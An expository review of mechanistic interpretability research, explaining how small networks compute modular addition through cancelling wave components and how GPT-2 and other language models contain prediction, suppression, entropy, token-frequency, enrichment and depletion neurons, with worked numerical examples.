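The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Adding b then means rotating by b steps, and stepping past p − 1 returns to 0, as the remainder requires. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a small transformer trained on this task represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p is a frequency. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle.

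For each candidate c, the network computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when w(a+b−c) is a multiple of 2π. Because p is prime, that happens only when c is the correct remainder.

A single frequency gives a very flat peak. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. Waves of different frequencies all peak at the right answer but mostly differ elsewhere, so adding several makes the right answer stand out. Nanda and colleagues' main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

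McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that a network needs only about log p randomly chosen frequencies to produce a clear gap between right and wrong answers. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew logarithmically with p, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

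The hard step is turning separate waves for a and b into a wave for a + b. The formula cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) contains products, but a neuron's input is only a weighted sum. The activation function has to supply the products, but it also produces other terms.

### Four neurons that cancel each other's errors

The algebra is simplest if neurons square their inputs, as in a construction from *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Each neuron has a phase φ, which shifts its cosine waves sideways. The neuron's input is cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ). It squares this sum and adds the result, multiplied by cos(wc+2φ), to the logit of each c, so its output vector consists of the values of cos(wc+2φ) for all c.

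First, rewrite the neuron's input:

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

Squaring it, with the identity cos²x = (1 + cos 2x)/2, gives the activation:

2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)]

Finally, multiply by cos(wc+2φ) and turn the product of two cosines into a sum:

contribution = cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)]

The first term in the brackets, the wanted one, contains no phase because the 2φ in the output vector cancels the 2φ that squaring produced. The other two terms change with φ. The table shows all three for neurons with phases 0, π/4, π/2 and 3π/4, leaving out the common factor cos²(w(a−b)/2).

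| Phase φ | Wanted term | Term with 2φ | Term with 4φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cos(w(a+b−c)) | 2cos(wc) | cos(w(a+b+c)) |
| π/4 | cos(w(a+b−c)) | −2sin(wc) | −cos(w(a+b+c)) |
| π/2 | cos(w(a+b−c)) | −2cos(wc) | cos(w(a+b+c)) |
| 3π/4 | cos(w(a+b−c)) | 2sin(wc) | −cos(w(a+b+c)) |
| Sum | 4cos(w(a+b−c)) | 0 | 0 |

The four neurons together add 4cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logit of c.

The neurons with phases 0 and π/2 have exactly opposite output vectors, but their outputs only partly cancel because their activations differ. The activations are proportional to 1 + cos(w(a+b)) and 1 − cos(w(a+b)), so when the network sums the outputs, the 1s cancel and the two cosines add. A squared activation is never negative, so the network needs two neurons with opposite output vectors to write a quantity that can have either sign.

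For these four neurons the reinforcement ratio, computed over the p logits, is 2/3. By that measure they cancel on balance, although their wanted parts reinforce each other perfectly. With N evenly spaced phases the ratio is N/6, so a large enough group scores well above 1. The unwanted parts cancel as long as the terms with 2φ and 4φ each sum to zero, which three neurons with phases 0, π/3 and 2π/3 would achieve.

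### From squaring to ReLU

The trained networks use ReLU, which can be written as ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The |x|/2 part behaves much like a square, since it is zero at zero and rises symmetrically on both sides. The x/2 part produces only terms with φ and 3φ, which cancel if the phases cover the whole circle. The four phases in the table cover only half the circle, so ReLU needs a wider spread.

ReLU also needs more neurons, because the sharp corner in |x| creates extra unwanted waves. Eight neurons spaced evenly around the circle leave an error of up to 18 per cent of the wanted term's peak, and adding more neurons reduces the error.

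He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested how well squaring can replace ReLU. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on modular addition with p = 23, then swapped the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to 3.6 per cent with x³ and 4.1 per cent with no nonlinearity, about what guessing would give. Only the symmetric part of the activation function seems to matter for accuracy.

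The weights of this network also closely match the idealised neurons. Each neuron uses a single frequency, its output phase is twice its input phase, and the neurons that share a frequency have phases spread almost evenly around the circle. Their magnitudes are similar too. A much stronger neuron would leave unwanted terms that the others could not cancel.

### What a trained transformer does

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 30 per cent of all pairs for p = 113, and it eventually answered nearly all of the remaining pairs correctly. For 433 of the neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. Neurons in each frequency group also write almost entirely at that group's frequency.

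They then tested this description by changing the network. Replacing the 433 activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss, the average negative log probability of the right answer, by only 3 per cent. In a stricter test, they kept only the parts of the activations that form cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and the loss fell by 77 per cent. The discarded parts were therefore slightly harmful, which suggests that they don't cancel perfectly in the real network. The original loss was only about 0.0000002, so the imperfection hardly matters in practice.

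Removing the ten output directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability (4.73). This is good evidence that the network depends on these waves, but it doesn't show how the ReLU neurons produce the products.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) answered this in *Modular addition without black-boxes* for a simpler transformer, where attention just averages the two inputs and the MLP has to do all the multiplying. The model adds modulo p = 59 and has 512 ReLU neurons and four main frequencies. As in the idealised case, each neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase.

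Suppose there were infinitely many neurons at one frequency, with one for every phase. Their sum would become an integral, which has an exact solution:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc+2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral as rectangles approximate the area under a curve. If we sort the neurons by phase, each one corresponds to a rectangle whose height is the curve's value at that phase and whose width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. The unwanted terms disappear because the curve's positive and negative areas cancel when we add them.

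When Yip and colleagues checked every input, the rectangles missed the true area by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. These figures are for the |x| half of ReLU, since the linear half integrates to zero. They also derived error bounds that don't require checking every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far wrong a rectangle can be near its own phase. Adding up these worst cases and the small errors in the doubled phases gives guaranteed bounds on the error of 48 to 70 per cent.

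These bounds are useful because assuming that the MLP outputs nothing would give an error of 100 per cent. Errors cancel when rectangles are too high in one place and too low in another, but this is much harder to prove than to measure. The calculation can't take account of it, which is the main reason the bounds are still at least ten times the true error.

The unwanted parts also cancel better than they would if the neurons' phases were random. For one of the frequencies, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and have a standard deviation of 0.049. Random phases would be spaced about as unevenly, but with 116 equally weighted neurons they would typically give an error of about a quarter, while the measured error is 5 per cent. Either the weights make up for the uneven gaps, or the phases are more regular over longer stretches than the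 gaps between neighbours suggest.

The account holds for most networks of this type but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds, and in 100 of them every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. For 82 per cent of the frequencies in those 100 networks, all the integration errors were below 10 per cent. The phases passed their test for being roughly evenly spread in only 54 of the 100.

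### The remaining factor and its false peaks

The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) remains after the cancellation. It is never zero when p is odd, so the right answer still gets the highest score, but the margin can be very small. With p = 113, k = 1 and a − b = 56, the factor is about 0.0002. Using several frequencies makes a small margin less likely, because a value of a − b that makes the factor tiny at one frequency usually doesn't at another.

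Expanding the factor shows what it does to the scores:

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c))

The last two terms peak at c = 2a and c = 2b, which are wrong answers unless a = b. He et al. prove that these false peaks remain even when the network uses every frequency and has perfectly balanced phases. The false peaks are half as high as the true peak, so the softmax still gives nearly all the probability to the right answer if the logits are large enough.

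Yip and colleagues found that their transformer partly repairs this. Because ReLU doesn't square its input, the factor here would be |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. If it were fully present, a formula that includes it should fit the logits best. That formula explains 86 per cent of the variation in the logits, while cos(w(a+b−c)) alone explains 98 per cent. They traced the difference to a weaker second wave in the neurons' inputs, usually at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)), which raises the right answer's score where the main wave is weakest. By the same algebra as above, the term lowers the scores at 2a and 2b.

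The false peaks arise because these neurons read a and b with the same phase. If a neuron reads a and b with different phases and its output phase is the sum of the two, the false peaks depend on the difference between the input phases and can cancel too. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) proves that six squaring neurons per frequency are enough to make the output depend only on a + b.

### Does training always find this solution?

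*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) gives a partial answer for networks with squared activations. It derives the waves from the tendency of training to maximise the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the next best. As *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem, if a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and achieves the largest margin, each neuron must have a single frequency and an output phase equal to the sum of its two input phases, and the network as a whole must use every frequency.

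The theorem is about groups of neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency.

The pattern doesn't depend on p being prime. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern of summed, evenly spread phases in a network with 1,024 neurons trained on a task equivalent to addition modulo 15. The pattern may also appear within a larger task. In a model trained on arithmetic with assigned variables, *Assign and Add* (2026) found a neuron whose inputs match the squared-activation construction almost perfectly, although one neuron can't show that a whole group cancels.

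The phases don't need exact spacing if there are enough neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) notes that with random phases and squared activations, the unwanted terms vanish as the number of neurons grows. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1. The wanted terms grow in proportion to the number of neurons, N, while what remains of the unwanted terms grows only with √N. For squaring neurons like those in the table, 100 random phases leave an error of about 16 per cent of the wanted term's peak.

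### How interference from superposition differs

Superposition also produces unwanted terms, but they are small from the start, and no other neuron has to be arranged to remove them.

Two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.036 in size, with either sign. Suppose a neuron reads the direction of one feature while ten others are active, all with strength 1. The ten overlaps partly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.036 × √10, or 0.11. The neuron's input is then about 1 if its feature is present and within about 0.11 of zero if not. With a bias of −0.5, a ReLU neuron outputs roughly 0.5 when the feature is present and exactly zero when it is absent, because the ReLU cuts off the error. If 200 other features were active, the error would be about 0.5, and the neuron would often be wrong.

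*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the example of a small network that computes absolute values to show that networks can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them.

The two kinds of cancellation respond differently when components are added or removed. Adding neurons with well-spread phases makes the addition network's answer cleaner, but adding active features under superposition makes each reading noisier. Deleting one of the four neurons in the table reduces the wanted part to 3cos(w(a+b−c)), and the unwanted part, which was zero, can then be as large as 3. Silencing an unrelated feature in superposition usually reduces the error instead. The addition networks with random phases fall in between, because they also rely on averaging, but over contributions that are each larger than the wanted one.

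### Do language models add this way?

Pretrained language models use some of the same waves. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports them in the outputs of MLP and attention layers and finds that the models' predictions depend on them.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models use the "clock" algorithm, its name for the method that Nanda and colleagues described. In these models, numbers lie on a helix, a curve that circles while moving forward. In the model the paper examines most closely, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn it into logits. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters describes the state at the last token better than a general-purpose fit with 27 dimensions. Interventions on the model also show that the helix affects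 the answer.

This is fairly strong evidence that the models represent the sum as a set of waves, but weaker evidence that they compute it in a particular way. The paper treats the a + b helix as the main sign of the clock algorithm, but Yip and colleagues' transformer also produces cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), by a different method. To show that a language model cancels unwanted terms as the small networks do, researchers would need to find neurons with the same frequency, well-spread input phases and matching output phases, and show that removing some of them brings the unwanted terms back.

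Ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, also requires information about the size of the answer. A wave with period 10 peaks at every number with the right last digit, so it can't distinguish 158 from 168. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B that could supply both kinds of information, since some promote a range of numbers and others promote a repeating pattern. The wave account and the "bag of heuristics" may therefore partly describe the same neurons, although the heuristics don't depend on exact cancellation.

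## Which neurons promote words, suppress them or set confidence?

Neurons in a language model have more varied roles than those in a modular addition network, whose outputs are all waves. In the upper layers, many fall into a few types according to how their output vectors affect token logits. Some raise the logits of a set of related tokens, and others lower the logits of such a set. A few change how confident the prediction is without promoting any particular token.

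### Neurons that reappear in every training run

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that form regardless of a model's random starting weights. They compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from different random weights. The model has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four copies whose activations were most closely correlated with its own over 100 million tokens. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly together.

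With so many candidates, the best match will show some correlation by chance. To correct for this, they repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and subtracted the best correlation found in that search from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four copies, was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or 1.3 per cent, passed the cut-off of 0.5, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size can't fully explain the difference, because Pythia-160M is barely larger than GPT-2 Small.

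Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. In the first two layers, many respond to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, there is a universal neuron that responds most to that letter on its own and next most to tokens that begin with it. In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons have one of three kinds of effect on the vocabulary.

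### Three shapes of effect on the vocabulary

The dot products of one neuron's output vector with all of GPT-2's unembedding vectors form a list of 50,257 numbers, one for each token. Gurnee and colleagues classify neurons by three statistics of this list:

- Variance measures how widely the numbers spread around their average.
- Skew is positive if the extreme values lie mostly above the average and negative if they lie mostly below it.
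- Kurtosis is high if a few values lie very far from the average. It is 3 for a normal distribution.

Suppose that the vocabulary has only 1,000 tokens. The table shows the statistics for three idealised neurons.

| Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 | Prediction |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression |
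| Raises 500 tokens by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |

Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis because they affect a few tokens strongly and barely affect the rest. They differ in the sign of their skew. Partition neurons have high variance because they affect most of the vocabulary.

GPT-2 Medium has clear examples of each type. One prediction neuron promotes the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually represent years. One suppression neuron suppresses tokens that contain an opening bracket. One partition neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses the rest. GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so this neuron makes the next token more likely to start a new word.

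### Promotion first, suppression last

In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle layer onwards. Near the end, the balance shifts abruptly towards suppression neurons. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and score output tokens, which might have caused this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern.

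Gurnee and colleagues argue that late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing tokens. This revises the 2022 conclusion of Geva and colleagues, who also saw strong suppression in the last few layers but concluded that layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

Suppression neurons are, unexpectedly, active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such a neuron becomes active when a year is plausible but not certain. A model has several prediction and suppression neurons for the same kind of token, each with some error, and their sum may estimate the chance of a year better than any one of them.

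For example, suppose the prediction neurons raise the logits of all years by 6 when the context only justifies an increase of 5. Strong activations in GPT-2 are always positive, so the prediction neurons can't lower those logits much. A suppression neuron can lower them by 1, which divides the years' odds against other tokens by about 2.7 and leaves the order among the years unchanged.

Suppression can also make one likely token less likely without raising the logits of the others. If ten tokens lead and the context rules out one of them, a neuron can lower that token's logit by 3. Raising the other nine logits by 3 would produce the same differences among the ten, but it would also widen the nine tokens' lead over the rest of the vocabulary and make the model overconfident.

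The timing of the activations supports this explanation only indirectly. A better test would be to ablate all the suppression neurons for one kind of token and check whether the model then predicts that kind too often.

### Pairs with opposite output vectors

According to Gurnee and colleagues, neurons with these roles often come in pairs with nearly opposite output vectors. In GPT-2 Medium, the output vectors of neuron 945 in layer 23 and neuron 2882 in layer 22 have a cosine of −0.886, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

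As in modular addition, a model without gating needs two neurons to push the residual stream strongly in either direction along one line. Such a pair differs from a single neuron whose output vector opposes its input weights.

Neither neuron in this pair is a prediction or suppression neuron. Neuron 945 has the 15th largest weight norm in the model, but its effect on the logits has the lowest variance of all. Training penalises large weights, so these would normally shrink if they did nothing useful. The neuron is in the last layer, so no later layer can use its output.

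When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at high values, the ranking of the correct next token barely changed, but the entropy of the prediction rose sharply. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. Neurons like this one are called entropy neurons, or sometimes confidence neurons. Forcing neuron 2882 on lowered the entropy instead.

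### How an entropy neuron works

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it could preserve every direction of the residual stream. They used singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly a matrix amplifies them, and found that the amplification drops almost to zero after about the 755th direction. The model has therefore learned to ignore about a dozen directions when it computes logits.

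Six neurons in the last MLP (584, 1611, 2123, 2378, 2870 and 2910) write almost entirely into these ignored directions. They affect the prediction through the final normalisation, which divides the whole residual stream by σ.

A small example uses a stream with four coordinates, a vocabulary of three words, and RMSNorm, for which σ is the square root of the average squared coordinate.

1. Before the neuron acts, the stream is (4, 4, 2, 0). The squared coordinates average 9, so σ = 3.
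2. The unembedding vectors of "cat", "dog" and "tree" are (2, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). None of them reads the fourth coordinate. Their dot products with the stream are 12, 9 and 3, and dividing by σ gives logits of 4, 3 and 1.
3. The entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 0, 8). The three dot products stay the same.
4. The squared coordinates now average 25, so σ = 5 and all three logits shrink to 60 per cent of their former size.

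| Word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 70.5% | 2.4 | 58.3% |
| dog | 3 | 26.0% | 1.8 | 32.0% |
| tree | 1 | 3.5% | 0.6 | 9.6% |

"Cat" is still the top word, but its probability is lower, and the entropy has risen from 0.71 to 0.90. If the next word is "cat", the neuron raises the loss from 0.35 to 0.54. If the next word is "tree", to which the model had given a low probability, the neuron lowers the loss by much more, from 3.35 to 2.34.

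The example also shows that a neuron with the opposite output vector doesn't always have the opposite effect. If the stream starts at (4, 4, 2, 0), adding 8 to the fourth coordinate and subtracting 8 from it both raise σ to 5. Subtracting 8 sharpens the prediction only if the fourth coordinate is already positive. The opposite effects of the pair in GPT-2 Medium therefore suggest that the stream usually already has a component along their shared line. This might explain why, in some cases Gurnee and colleagues noticed, raising neuron 945's activation lowered the entropy.

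Cancellation in a direction that the unembedding ignores can therefore still affect the prediction, because it changes σ.

### Tests that hold the normalisation fixed

If we held σ at 3 in the example, the neuron would have no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 Small. On 25,600 tokens of web text, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, once with σ recomputed and once with σ held at its original value.

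Fixing σ made the effect of the six entropy neurons much smaller, but hardly changed the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons. Direct logit attribution does not measure the share of a neuron's effect that passes through σ. Across the last layer, this share is largest for the neurons that write most into the ignored directions. For entropy neurons, it is about 80 per cent in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

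The difference between models may come partly from dropout, a training technique that sets random values in the network to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M and found that the weakest directions have less effect in the one trained with dropout. They suggest that this encourages entropy neurons to form, but they didn't test this.

Baroni and colleagues ran a different kind of test, using the version of GPT-2 Medium that they had fine-tuned to work with a constant in place of σ. Setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average raised the loss in the original model but made no difference in the version without σ. Ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps also weakened the three neurons, so part of the drop in their effect may come from the fine-tuning itself.

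The version without σ was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons may have contributed, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase is large enough that something else probably did too.

### When entropy neurons are active

Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons on ordinary text by capping one of them, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small, at its average activation. The loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose, sometimes by a lot, where it had confidently predicted the wrong token. In one example, the text misspells "Mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model confidently predicts "otherapy", and the neuron's high activation reduces the loss when something else follows. Neuron 3228 in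 the last layer of Llama 2 7B behaves similarly.

Repeated text is a useful test case because the model can predict it with great confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each appearing twice in a row. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it, so loss and entropy fall sharply during the second copy. When the researchers limited neuron 2378 to its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70 per cent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

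Limiting neurons 584 and 2123 in the same way slightly raised the entropy, so the six neurons share a mechanism but don't always change the entropy in the same direction.

The induction heads that make the model confident in copying also help activate neuron 2378, which moderates that confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the strongest of these heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activation dropped considerably. With three heads disabled this way, it was close to its level in the first copy.

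### Neurons that follow word frequency

A model that can't predict the next token from context could fall back on how common each token is overall. Pythia-410M does something like this. Its predictions tend to be closer to the token frequencies in its training data when their entropy is higher (the correlation between entropy and distance from those frequencies is −0.63).

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the model's last layer that control this distance, and called them token-frequency neurons. Such a neuron changes each token's logit roughly in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, adding 0.1 times the log frequency to every logit multiplies the common token's odds against the rare one by 1,000^0.1, or about 2. Subtracting it instead halves those odds.

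The test resembles the one for entropy neurons. The researchers ablated a neuron, restored the logits' component along the log-frequency direction to its original value, and checked how much of the ablation's effect remained. For five neurons in Pythia-410M, restoring this component removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

One of the five, neuron 417, moves predictions towards the overall token frequencies by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones. This makes sense if the model favours common tokens too much, which Stolfo and colleagues conclude it does on average. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another but the model rates it 4,000 times as likely, halving the model's ratio to 2,000 brings it closer to the true one. A neuron's effect on confidence therefore depends on both its output vector and the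 prediction it acts on.

Two later papers study rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) ablates neurons in several models, including Pythia models, and measures the effect on English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary. A small group of neurons with an unusually large effect on these words emerges during training. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) finds that in Pythia-410M and a second model, the neurons that most influence rare tokens are spread across the MLP and do not form a separate module. The neurons in these studies need not follow log frequency, since a neuron could also influence rare tokens by promoting a few specific ones.

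### Do entropy neurons restrain copying?

The result for neuron 2378 raises the question of whether entropy neurons affect which answer a model gives when the prompt contradicts what it has learned. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They counted "Italy" as copied from the context, "France" as stored knowledge, and any other answer as neither. They then set a small group of entropy neurons in the last layer to their average activations, and compared the result with ablations of 100 random groups of the same size.

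In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating almost any random group of neurons did, and most of the changes were to copying. This table shows what share of each kind of answer switched to copying.

| Original answer in Phi-1.5 | Entropy neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| From stored knowledge | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 0.3% |

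Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying, and their figures support a modest version of this claim. In Phi-1.5, the neurons rarely determine whether the model answers from stored knowledge or from the context, and most of the effect is on answers that came from neither. The paper reports shifts towards copying of 2 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, 3.3 per cent in GPT-2 and 6.2 per cent in Llama-3-8B. The overall effect also stood out less in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where it was larger than the effect of only about 91 to 93 per cent of the random groups.

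We should expect small effects here, because the models always gave their top-ranked token, and shrinking every logit by the same factor can't change which token that is. The answers that did change must have changed for another reason, such as the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. Another possible cause in models with LayerNorm is its learned shift, which adds a fixed amount to each logit however large σ is. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities would make the test more sensitive to changes in confidence.

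### The same types in gated models

These classes also appear in gated models but are harder to define there. Negating both a neuron's linear input weights and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged but flips the sign of the skew, so the output weights alone can't show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a set of tokens.

Some gated neurons can both promote and suppress the same word. Gerstner and Schütze describe neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B, which promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. This neuron has the same two effects as an opposite-vector pair in GPT-2, although it can only have one of them on any given token. For many of the neurons they examined, the strongest activations of one sign were much larger than those of the other, so a single label can still describe a neuron fairly once its activations are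 known. As in GPT-2, neurons with these concentrated effects tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo-7B.

The criteria for entropy neurons also need adjusting. Gurnee and colleagues and Stolfo and colleagues both looked for long output vectors, but Tighidet and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B the neurons that write into the ignored directions have shorter output vectors than the rest. These neurons may still make large contributions, but selecting neurons without considering length may also include some that barely change σ. As a result, "entropy neuron" means slightly different things in different papers.

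*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) keeps the length criterion. It takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selects the ten whose effect on the logits has the lowest variance. Base models and the versions trained further, for example to follow instructions, share most of these neurons, with very similar weights. The paper suggests that entropy neurons therefore can't explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence. This doesn't quite follow, because the same neuron could be more active in one model than in the other. Ruling that out would require comparing the neurons' activations on the same text and measuring how much each neuron changes σ.

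## When do MLP layers remove what earlier layers wrote?

An MLP layer removes a vector from the residual stream by adding the negative of that vector. A single neuron does this if its output vector points against the direction that activates it. Many neurons can also do it together, even if none of them writes against its own input direction. Results from studies of single neurons and whole layers seem to conflict about where in the model this happens, largely because the studies measure different things.

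### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

In a model without gating, the cosine between a neuron's reading weights and its output vector shows how the neuron changes what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron with a cosine near 1 an enrichment neuron, because it adds more of the direction it detects, and one with a cosine near −1 a depletion neuron, because it subtracts that direction. For example, if a direction in the residual stream represents the prediction "review", an enrichment neuron that detects it strengthens the prediction, while a depletion neuron weakens it. A neuron with a cosine near 0 writes in a direction unrelated to the one it detects.

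Gated neurons have two sets of reading weights, and Gerstner and Schütze measure the cosine similarity between each set and the output vector. They treat any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero. Since the sign of the gate's cosine is arbitrary, this gives six classes.

| Class | Cosine of linear input and output | Cosine of gate and output (ignoring sign) | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
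| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | Adds more of the direction the gate detects |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | Adds more of a direction if a separate condition holds |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | Subtracts the direction the gate detects |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | Subtracts a direction if a separate condition holds |
| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 | Raises or lowers the gate's direction, depending on a separate input |
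| Orthogonal output | near 0 | below 0.5 | Writes a direction unlike either input |

Suppose a conditional depletion neuron's gate detects that a verb is likely to come next, its linear input detects "review", and its output vector is −0.2 times the "review" direction. If the gate value is 3, Swish gives 2.86. The neuron then subtracts 0.57 units of "review" when the stream contains one unit, and adds 0.57 when it contains minus one. It therefore moves the "review" component towards zero whether that component is positive or negative, whereas an ungated neuron acts strongly for only one sign.

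If the gate value is −1, Swish gives −0.27. When the input contains one unit of "review", the neuron now adds 0.05 units. A slightly negative gate value thus turns a conditional depletion neuron into a weak enrichment neuron, and a conditional enrichment neuron into a weak depletion neuron.

A cosine of 0.5 is far beyond chance in the 3,072-dimensional stream of Llama-3.2-3B, where cosines between unrelated directions typically have a size of about 0.02. But the threshold only loosely describes what a neuron does. When a neuron has a cosine of −0.5, only a quarter of its squared output length opposes what it reads, and the rest lies in other directions. Even in GPT-2, where these cosines rarely go beyond ±0.8, more than a third usually lies in other directions. Gerstner and Schütze accordingly suggest that enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" in response to "Ireland",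 rather than simply copying their input.

The terms have since changed. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) notes that Gerstner and colleagues later sorted gated neurons into "strengthening" and "weakening" ones, comparing each cosine with those of mismatched pairs of weights.

### Enrichment early, depletion late

In all 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median cosine between a neuron's linear input and output weights is generally positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal-output class, and more than 80 per cent of those are conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, about half of the neurons fall outside the orthogonal-output class. In the last few layers, fewer neurons pass the 0.5 threshold, and those that do are often depletion or proportional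 change neurons. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in their later-middle layers.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add facts related to the words in the text, and that the late ones remove attributes that aren't needed to predict the next token. Their evidence comes from weights and a few case studies, so it doesn't show that the model relies on these neurons for either function. They planned ablations to test this.

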